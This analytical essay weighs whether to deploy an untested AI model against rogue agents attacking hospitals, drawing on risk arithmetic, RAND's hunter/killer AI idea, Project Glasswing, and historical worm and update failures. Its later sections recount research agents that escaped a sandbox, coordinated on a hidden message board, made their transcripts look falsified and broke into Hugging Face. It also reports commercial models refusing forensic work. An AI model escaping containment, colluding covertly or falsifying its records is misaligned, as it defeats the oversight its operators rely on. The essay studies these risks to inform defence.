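With everything else unchanged, testing is worthwhile unless p, the chance of catastrophe, grows by more than about 2.7 percentage points a day. That would be a fast crisis, with p rising from 30% to over 38% between Monday and Thursday.

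The same calculation supports the adviser if the choice is between deploying tonight and testing for the full three weeks. If p rises by one percentage point a day, it will reach 51% by the end, and testing first would leave a total risk of about 30%, compared with 23.5% for deploying at once. Even tests that caught every dangerous model would leave a risk of 28%. On these numbers, deploying tonight is safer than testing for three weeks, but testing for three days is safer still.

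It's hard to say how fast p would grow. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on small AI models that could spread across cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman think such a replicator would be hard to shut down, because there would be no central point to switch off, but that it might spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. In the example above, three days of testing stop being worthwhile if p doubles in less than about eight and a half days. A replicator that doubled every three days would therefore seem at first to justify skipping the tests.

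But the chance of catastrophe doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of infected devices. Going from ten infected TV boxes to twenty makes almost no difference, while going from half of a country's hospitals to all of them might make an enormous difference, since patients would have nowhere else to go. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was unimpressed by the TV boxes, and Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* quotes him detecting "vendor exaggeration". The minister should ask what the agents could do on Thursday that they can't do on Monday, which a graph of infected machines doesn't show.

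The adviser might instead argue that the tests are unreliable. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra settled little, so a catch rate of 60% may be optimistic. In the example, testing is still worthwhile if it catches more than about 20% of dangerous models. Tests can also raise false alarms, which are not included in the example. If false alarms led officials to withhold more than about 18% of safe models, the minister would do better to skip testing.

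These are fair objections, but they also weaken the adviser's position. If three days of tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, it's harder to see how she knows that q is only 10%. She may have months of the company's own test results. If she doesn't, she is guessing, and the minister should ask whether the decision would change if q were twice as high. At a q of 20%, deploying at once gives a risk of 32%, which is worse than never using the new model.

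### When the case is good

A fast-growing crisis favours deployment because each day spent testing allows more harm. This applies only if the new model could prevent that harm. If the agents have already done most of the damage they can do, hurrying would achieve little.

The new model must also do much better than anything else the minister could use. Suppose that a tested model, already on the market, could cut the risk from 30% to 20%, while the untested one could cut it to 15%. The fair comparison is with the tested model rather than with the technicians, so the untested model's gain is five points instead of fifteen, and the break-even risk falls from 18% to about 6%. Whether a stronger AI would halve the risk from a rogue one is a technical question, and the answer may well be different for finding the agents than for getting rid of them.

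Of the conditions, a low q is the easiest to assume and the hardest to check. It's more believable if the company has finished most of its tests, and if the new model is a small step up from one that people have used safely for months. It's also more believable if the model is allowed to do less. A model that reads network records and suggests where the agents might be hiding has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe than one that breaks into machines and deletes things. But q could easily be higher during such a crisis than in normal times, particularly if the same company built both the agents and the new model.

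Finally, a lot depends on whether people could undo the harm if the new model went wrong. The formula counts every catastrophe as equally bad, so it overstates the danger of deploying if the new model's failure would be the milder disaster and understates it if that failure would be worse. Suppose the agents could shut down hospitals for months, while a much more capable misaligned AI could permanently take control away from people, and the second disaster is ten times as bad. With p at 30% and r at 50%, the break-even risk then falls from 18% to about 1.5%, which makes the adviser's one-in-ten gamble far too risky.

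The case for deploying is stronger if technicians can reliably switch the new model off and restore the hospitals' systems from backups. Suppose that a dangerous model would then do nothing to stop the agents and would add a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe they threaten. If that catastrophe counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.30 from waiting, 0.40 from deploying a dangerous model and 0.15 from deploying a safe one. The minister should therefore deploy unless the model is more than 60% likely to be dangerous. The adviser hardly needs to know whether the model is safe in this case, but she does need to be sure that the off switch and the backups work.

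## Could a more capable AI defeat a rogue one?

The adviser assumed in her calculation that a safe new model would halve the risk from the agents. That number was invented, and little published work would help her find a better one.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, addresses this question only for the worst cases, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer looks at three things the United States might do quickly and alone: explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shut down the internet, or use AI tools against the rogue AI. The AI tools seem to him more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative.

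One tool is what Vermeer calls "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to change their own code to survive in new places and compete with the rogue. Ideally they would have a kill switch, but he treats this as optional, partly because the rogue might find and use it. Digital vermin would do little to help the minister, since the hospitals need the same computers for their patients.

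The other tool is hunter/killer AI, which would spread through networks, find the rogue AI and remove it. Vermeer lists three requirements:

1. It can get into new systems and keep running there.
2. It can disrupt, contain or remove a rogue AI that adapts and has a lot of computing power.
3. It stays under human control, or is effectively aligned with people.

He assumes developers could meet the first requirement, because a rogue AI with the same skill would already exist. He is much less sure that one system could meet both of the others.

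Vermeer uses "AI tools" to mean narrow models whose ability to act on their own has been removed or restricted. The company is offering the minister a general-purpose model, so even Vermeer's limited optimism about tools doesn't apply to it. There is also some tension within the paper, because a program that breaks into computers and outwits an adaptable opponent doesn't sound very narrow or restricted.

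Others have made similar but vaguer proposals. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) wants American AI strategy to include systems that can "fight back", which could mean anything from a better spam filter to a hunter/killer AI.

### Strong enough to win, weak enough to control

Vermeer's main concern is that a hunter may have to be beyond human control to be strong enough to win. Waiting for a person's approval slows the hunter down against a rogue that acts without it. He suggests that a second AI could supervise the hunter, but its limits might leave the hunter too weak to compete.

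He also sees an advantage for the defenders in computing power. The rogue AI would probably have to break into scattered machines to get it, while a government could give its hunter whole data centres. This might make up for the limits on the hunter, if more computing power does make an AI more capable.

A more capable AI would clearly have an advantage in some jobs. With a data centre, defenders can run thousands of copies of a model to read network records, search code for flaws and check one another's work. But computing power doesn't give them permission to enter a locked computer in another country. The advantage is also smaller against a rogue AI that can rent good hardware, as the ones in Ånestrand's timeline do.

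The data centres are also an argument for using a tested model. If computing power can compensate for tight control, it can probably compensate for somewhat lower ability too, at least on work that many copies can share. The adviser would need to show that a thousand copies of the best tested model couldn't do the job.

Strength and control conflict more when the hunter has to enter computers without their owners' help. If a hospital's own technicians install a cleaning tool and let it inspect their machines, it doesn't need to break in or spread by itself, and they can remove it later. A true hunter/killer AI is meant for machines whose owners don't know about the problem, won't cooperate or can't be reached, so nobody there is ready to stop it if it goes wrong.

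An AI sent to stop a rogue one could also do damage without having any aims of its own. If its instructions were vague, it might treat a neighbouring company's network as part of its job, much as GPT-6 Astra strayed outside the UK AISI exercises.

### From the first alarm to a working hospital

To end the emergency, defenders have to detect the agents, work out who or what is behind them, find the flaw that lets them in, write a fix, install it, remove the copies and restore the hospital's services. These jobs overlap, and a more capable model would help much more with some than with others.

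A more capable AI could plausibly help detect rogue agents. A model can read far more records than a technician can, and a better model might spot agents that have learned to look like ordinary software. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a bank that used Claude Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. This is a single success that the developer chose to publish, and it involved fraud rather than rogue agents. Detection also depends on which records a hospital has kept.

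Working out who is behind the agents depends more on other people. A model can compare the agents' code and behaviour with earlier cases, but the decisive evidence may be in the records of a cloud company, an AI developer or a foreign government, and whoever holds it has to agree to share it.

AI has improved most at finding flaws and writing fixes. After that, the work slows down again, because technicians have to check that a fix doesn't break anything and can't restart a machine in the middle of an operation. Restoring service also takes clean backups, working hardware and enough staff.

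Suppose the new model does the first four jobs ten times as fast as the best tested model and does not change how long the rest take. The hours here are invented, and each job starts when the previous one ends.

| Job | With the best tested model | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the agents | 12 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Work out who is behind them | 12 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Find the flaw | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
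| Write and check the fix | 12 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Install the fix | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Remove the copies | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Restore service | 240 hours | 240 hours |
| Total | 19.5 days | 17.25 days |

A tenfold improvement on four of the seven jobs gets the hospital back to normal only about 12% sooner, although the fix is in place after 5.25 days instead of 7.5. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 30% and rises by one percentage point a day until the fix is in place, the new model leaves it at about 35% instead of 37.5%. Deploying the model therefore reduces the overall risk only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 3.5%, so a model with a 10% chance would be a bad choice.

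However, the table assumes that the tested model eventually finds the flaw. If it could search for a month and never find it, the new model would be worth far more than two days. So the minister should ask whether the new model can do something the tested ones can't do at all, since doing the same work faster may not help much.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The best public evidence on AI and software repair comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) launched in April with companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft. As with OpenAI's Daybreak, only selected defenders could take part. They used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software so they could fix them before attackers had a similar model.

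After a month, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that a stronger model can help find many more flaws, although Mozilla may also have looked harder the second time.

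The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and he objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would let outsiders check. If he is right, the minister could get much the same help from models already on sale. Anthropic partly agrees. It says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

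Both sides agree that people have fixed few of the flaws. According to figures copied by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) by 22 May, and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes. Known fixes had risen from 6% to only 12% of reported flaws.

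Other counts are lower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of about 0.6%. That rate is unfairly low, because the 37,966 findings include what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, which are all the crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced, before anyone had checked them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes 5,276 findings as real and distinct. Using that number is fairer and gives a rate of about 4%. It's still unclear why Anthropic's public list shows 217 fixes when its dashboard shows 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap in September and wondered whether anyone was reviewing the list properly.

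Some of the delay is harmless. Many of the flaws were new when Anthropic first published its numbers, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic admits that its reports are adding to an overloaded system. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

A two-week fix would weaken the adviser's claim that there is no time to test. If the new model found the flaw tonight, two of the three weeks of testing would be over before the hospitals had anything to install. In a real emergency, engineers would drop their other work and probably finish much sooner. Even so, the adviser should say how long she expects the fix to take before she makes that claim.

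An AI's mistakes also take up people's time. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones. During a crisis, technicians who check false reports have less time for real ones. A more capable model might make fewer of these mistakes, but the minister wouldn't know without testing it.

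### Who is allowed to make the repair

How quickly flaws get fixed depends heavily on who owns the software. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos that was already on sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster than the open-source work largely because the businesses were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These counts probably include many small problems, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 629 open-source fixes, but the difference is so large that permission to change the code must matter a great deal.

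A stronger model can help find software flaws and write the fixes. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos for both, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). People still have to decide whether to trust each fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

Installing a fix can take longer than all the work before it. Anthropic describes a convention in which researchers wait around 45 days after a fix comes out before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. This period doesn't measure how long updates take, but the industry wouldn't need it if most people updated within a day. Hospitals may benefit more from the familiar measures Anthropic also recommends, such as setting up networks more securely, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full records. These protect a network even when a fix is late.

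### Removing copies faster than they spread

Speed matters most if the agents keep copying themselves while technicians remove them. Suppose the number of copies would double every three days if nobody intervened, or grow by about 26% a day. If technicians remove 15% of the copies each day, the number still grows by about 7% a day, because 1.26 × 0.85 is about 1.07. After 30 days there are nearly eight times as many copies as at the start.

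If a better tool lets defenders remove 25% of the copies a day instead, the number shrinks, because 1.26 × 0.75 is about 0.95. After 30 days, fewer than a fifth of the copies are left. The number shrinks only if defenders remove more than about 21% a day. A fairly small improvement can decide the outcome if it raises removal above that rate, but even a large one only delays defeat if removal stays below it. This is the best technical argument for a stronger model, since the tested tools might fall just short of that rate.

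But defenders can also slow the spread. Suppose they fix half of the vulnerable machines and this halves the rate of growth, so that the copies double every six days. They then grow by only about 12% a day, and the original tool, which removes 15%, is enough. Vermeer similarly proposes combining AI tools with internet restrictions that would limit the rogue's spread.

A real rogue AI wouldn't follow these equations for long. It might hide better as defenders removed the copies that were easiest to find, and a single missed copy that doubled every three days would become about a thousand in a month. It might also find new ways in. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* raises the possibility that AI will let attackers look for new flaws during an attack instead of months beforehand. If the rogue AI could do this, defenders would have to find and fix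 each new flaw just as quickly, and a stronger model would help more than in the example.

### Does defence keep up with attack?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks that stories of AI takeover underestimate the defenders. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the AI 2027 forecast gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and disease sensors.

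He applies the same reasoning to computers. In the short term, if only an attacker has a superhuman tool for finding flaws, the attacker will find many. But if everyone has such a tool, developers will run it on their code before release, leaving attackers few flaws to exploit. He supports this with a downward trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, though the numbers come from a survey he had an AI compile. In May 2026, Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reported that he was promoting AI-assisted formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification.

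Glasswing is an early trial of part of this idea, and the results are mixed. Some defenders got a strong model before the public did, but most of the flaws reported to open-source projects are still unfixed. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even if defensive AI improves faster than offensive AI, small organisations and local governments may lack the tools or people who can use them. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, some in healthcare, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

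Buterin's argument gives little support to emergency deployment, because he wants defences in place before an attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence and use it to attack. A hunter/killer AI with access to every hospital in the country would be vulnerable to this kind of takeover.

Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, replied to Vitalik Buterin on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it's possible, but points out that we deal with murder by catching murderers because we can't put everyone in body armour. This is a fair argument for hunter/killer AI, since nobody can replace every old hospital computer overnight.

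He also doubts that defenders could safely be six months behind a misaligned superintelligence. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so a six-month delay seemed fine. Both mean a far more powerful AI than the agents in the hospitals. A somewhat older but tested defender should be easier to justify against weaker agents.

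Two other replies raise more fundamental objections. Abram Demski objected that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs are on the same side, so people would be asking the attackers to design the defences. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. Glasswing shows that companies sometimes prepare a defence early, but it is only one example, and it comes from a field where large companies have an obvious interest in paying for defence.

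Kokotajlo thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, as long as the most powerful ones aren't. This weakens the adviser's case for deploying the new model, because it may be the most powerful in the world and nobody has finished checking whether it is misaligned.

### Which emergencies need a stronger model?

A stronger model would help most if the rogue agents depended on a flaw or a disguise that no tested model could find, and if one organisation could repair the software everywhere. For example, a browser maker can update most users' browsers remotely. The new model might then be needed only to find the problem. It could work on a copy of the code, and engineers could check and release the fix themselves. The minister would then get most of the benefit without letting the model into a hospital's computer systems.

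A stronger model would help if defenders were removing copies of the rogue AI almost as fast as it spread and had no other way to slow it. The model would have to act quickly on live machines, so the conflict between strength and control is hardest to avoid in this case. The minister would have to believe both that the new model would let defenders remove copies faster than the rogue AI could make them and that they could still stop the new model afterwards.

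In the hospital case as described so far, a stronger model would probably add little. The agents must be small enough to run on ordinary computers, and hospitals often haven't installed available fixes for known flaws in their old machines. The hospitals need technicians who can visit machines, suppliers who will approve changes, and clean backups.

The new model would add nothing if the rogue agents were running only on computers that neither it nor the defenders could get into, or if nobody could undo the harm, as when criminals have already read stolen patient records. It also wouldn't help if the rogue AI were so far ahead that the new model lost to it. In that case the minister might be giving the rogue AI a valuable model to steal or copy.

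The global catastrophe Vermeer describes is the hardest case. A rogue AI able to cause one might be too capable for any tested model to defeat, so the need for a stronger model would be greatest. But a hunter AI would need comparable abilities to defeat it, and people would be relying on their control of that AI after losing control of a similar one.

The minister can learn something about which kind of emergency this is before deciding. Technicians could put captured agents and the affected software on isolated computers and ask the best tested model to find the flaw and write a fix. If it succeeds by morning, the hospitals don't need the new model for that job. If it fails, the technicians could give the new model the same task on the same computers. That would still be risky, because AI agents escaped supposedly isolated test environments more than once in 2026.

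## What have defenders done in real computer emergencies?

The best documented of those escapes began at OpenAI in July 2026 and ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sealed test environments and fetched software through a storage server called Artifactory. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, an agent used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet. Two days later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

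Researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a hidden message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had exercises they could not complete honestly, and they were looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Nobody had told them to attack, so they were rogue AIs, and the first claim in the argument for emergency deployment was true in this case.

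### A weekend at Hugging Face

The break-in started on a Saturday, and in under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access to several clusters (groups of linked servers). *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that they rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed one path. A technician working through a checklist would have struggled to keep up with them.

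Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts the company's security alerts with spotting the break-in. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several monitoring systems had raised signals, and nobody gave them enough weight or put them together during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

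On Monday, 13 July, the security team cut off network access, and the agents' last recorded action came that afternoon. Hugging Face then closed the two flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and tightened the rules about what could run on its clusters. Security teams took all these steps long before they had AI. Some of the weaknesses were ordinary too. For example, the agents gained control of several clusters at once with a single stolen credential because somebody had given a shared account far too many rights.

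Hugging Face was also lucky. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped then, so the defenders can't take all the credit for ending the attack. The agents were also fairly careful. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noticed that whenever they sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Destructive agents could have done a great deal of damage between Saturday and Monday.

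### The models that refused

Hugging Face needed AI mainly to find out what had happened. The agents had left more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys, and the company had to work out which machines they had touched and which credentials they had taken. This was urgent because an intruder can come back with any stolen credential that nobody replaces. The agents had made the work difficult by splitting, compressing and scrambling their data. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

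The security team first tried leading commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because investigators have to show them real attack commands and malicious code to analyse an attack, and the safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Other American models might not have helped either. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also has protections designed to block cyber work.

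So Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, where no outside company could block the requests or see the stolen credentials in the logs. The team used GLM-5.2 to unscramble most of the agents' hidden commands, according to the company's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

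Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 for forensic analysis, while people cut the network connection and rebuilt the machines. Some press coverage overstated the model's role. CNA described Hugging Face as using it "to rein in a rogue agent", and Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had used it to detect the attack.

Hugging Face did turn to another AI in a hurry when it was under attack by AI, so the adviser might still cite the case. But the company chose a less restricted model, not a more capable one. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) also says the Chinese model's advantage was control rather than performance. That model, GLM-5.2, had been public for about a month and was already popular with developers, so its behaviour was familiar.

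The models Hugging Face tried first failed because of their developers' rules, and a developer can change a rule much faster than it can finish testing a new model. In the hospital case, the minister could phone Anthropic and ask it to lift the block for one group of investigators. OpenAI did something similar for Hugging Face. By 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, it had admitted the company to its trusted access programme for defenders. The programme existed during the attack, but Hugging Face wasn't yet part of it.

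Hugging Face did take some risk. It advises other companies to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", which suggests it wished it had done so itself. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also tells security teams to plan for refusals. If Hugging Face hadn't vetted GLM-5.2 for this work, using it was a small emergency deployment of an untested model. The risk was low because the model was studying records of the attack. If it made a mistake, or followed instructions the agents had hidden in their code, the most likely result was a wrong account of events. That could still have been serious if, for example, it led the team to overlook a stolen password, but staff could check the findings against other records.

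People drew different lessons from the refusals. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions". Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that defenders are at a disadvantage if safety rules bind them while attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, thought developers should decide more carefully who gets which abilities instead of removing safeguards for everyone.

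Kothari's answer fits the case best, because attackers also claim to be defenders. About two weeks before the attack, the Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers could get round GLM-5.2's limits just by telling it they wanted to protect their company. If commercial models dropped their limits for anyone who said this, they would help Hugging Face and its attackers equally. Checking who is asking takes some time, but much of it can happen before an emergency.

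A hospital would also have more trouble running its own model than Hugging Face did. One reader of the disclosure asked whether smaller victims were helpless without expensive servers, and another replied that four small AI workstations would be enough. Even if that's right, few hospitals have those workstations and someone who knows how to use them for this.

### Nobody knew whose agents they were

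When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Investigators following up found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The two companies then realized they were investigating the same incident, which had ended a week earlier.

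Schneier writes that if the model had been Chinese, the incident would have been an international crisis. For about a week, nobody at Hugging Face could have ruled out that it was Chinese. A government that wanted to strike back during that week would have had to guess whom to target, and a stronger model couldn't have helped much without OpenAI's records.

The attacker's identity complicates the case for emergency deployment. The main attacker was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents. Someone might want the same qualities in a model to hunt intruders. If a minister had asked OpenAI on 13 July for its most capable unreleased model to help Hugging Face, OpenAI could have sent the same model that had carried out the attack, because it didn't yet know what its agents had done.

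OpenAI might not have agreed, because the model was a prototype that only a few staff used and that it never meant to release. Using a model related to the attacker would also have been risky, because a fresh copy might have helped the intruders even if it had been given a different task. Wijk and colleagues describe newly started agents finding the message board, greeting the others with excitement and joining projects unrelated to their own assignments.

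Wijk and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and left much of the work to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were also partly false, because the agents recorded in them had found a way to make it look as though they had run different commands. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. Even so, defenders who rely on an AI to read a rogue AI's records have to consider that both the reader and the records could be wrong.

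### The developers slow down

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected them probing OpenAI's research network, but the staff on call advised that the exercise did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the Artifactory server, OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. Hacking exercises resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages for one another and another route to the internet.

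The second attempt was much more thorough. On 20 July OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, cut most network connections and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July they had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down.

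OpenAI owned the model, controlled the computers and had the full attention of its executives, but still took nine days to find every running version. A hunter model that had spread through hundreds of hospitals would be harder to track down, which gives the minister reason to be cautious when somebody promises an off switch.

More pauses followed. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks. The paused training prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After its models broke into three organisations, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted hacking evaluations by outside parties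 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In another incident in September, an agent in training at OpenAI got past a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI responded by pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

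Two companies had a series of real incidents with rogue agents, and they responded each time by running their best models less, even though they were competing fiercely and delays cost them money. No one at either company seems to have proposed sending a newer model after the agents. At first sight, this is strong evidence against the scenarios in which people answer an AI emergency with a stronger AI.

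OpenAI had little reason to deploy an untested stronger AI. The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so pausing its work didn't leave anyone to suffer. The runaway agents were also on OpenAI's own computers, so a pause was the most direct way to stop them. A minister dealing with runaway agents in forty hospitals would have neither advantage. The agents would carry on even if every AI company in the world stopped training that night.

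The pauses therefore show how developers behave once they have contained an attack, or when they can contain it by switching off their own machines, but not what they would do while an attack was still spreading. Several of the written scenarios assume that developers always race ahead, and the pauses make that harder to believe.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests a more realistic version of the minister's problem. In an emergency that autumn, the strongest model OpenAI could have offered might have been one that it had tested and decided not to release. Its known failure to stay within its limits would have made it a poor choice for work inside a hospital network. The adviser would have had to argue that the crisis was bad enough to ignore the test results, instead of arguing that unfinished tests would probably turn out well.

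### The worm that removed a worm

Nobody ended the July attack by releasing an AI onto other people's computers, but in 2003 somebody tried something similar with an ordinary program.

On 11 August of that year, a worm called Blaster began to spread among Windows computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Blaster made many computers crash repeatedly, and it was due to start flooding a Microsoft update site with traffic on 16 August. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Blaster used almost four weeks before the outbreak, but many people hadn't installed it.

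A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, to remove it. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, restarted the machine, and then searched for more computers to fix. It was programmed to delete itself if it ran in 2004 or later. Welchia was a crude version of the hunter/killer AI that RAND describes, and it met the requirement of getting into machines whose owners were doing nothing.

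Welchia looked for new machines by sending small signals to huge numbers of addresses to see which ones answered. So many copies did this at once that networks slowed down or stopped working. Welchia disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in systems, and in September it knocked out the State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours. Its expiry date was more than four months away when it began spreading, so technicians had to disconnect infected machines, patch them and remove Welchia, much as they had been doing with Blaster.

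Nobody knows whether the author tested Welchia. A test on five or ten computers would probably have gone well, because a few copies don't send enough traffic to clog a network. The damage came from the number of copies, so it was worst when Welchia was spreading most successfully. A minister who successfully tests a hunter AI in one hospital could miss the same kind of problem.

The situation was also less urgent than it seemed. By the time Welchia appeared, the date for the attack on Microsoft's update site had passed, and Microsoft had defused the attack by retiring the targeted address. Owners could protect their computers by installing the patch themselves.

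### An update that went everywhere at once

Unlike Welchia's author, CrowdStrike had full permission to run software on its customers' computers. CrowdStrike is the security company that OpenAI later hired to check its findings about the July attack. Its Falcon software has deep access to Windows so that it can watch for attacks.

Attackers often change their methods, so CrowdStrike sends Falcon frequent small updates that describe what to look for. It treated these as data rather than new software, so it checked them less and sent them to all customers at once. This was a sensible response to a real need for speed, and most of the updates caused no trouble. On 19 July 2024, when there was no particular emergency, the company sent one out to help Falcon recognise newly observed attack techniques.

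The update required Falcon to examine a 21st piece of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had tested this type of update before, but the earlier versions had never actually used the 21st item. An automatic checker should have caught the mistake but missed it because of a separate fault in the checker.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations and appointments. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

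CrowdStrike stopped the update after little more than an hour, but many of the machines that already had it crashed every time they started, before they could receive the corrected file. Technicians had to go to them one by one and delete the faulty file by hand, often after unlocking the disk with a long recovery key. CrowdStrike said that about 97% of its Windows installations were working again by 25 July, nearly a week later.

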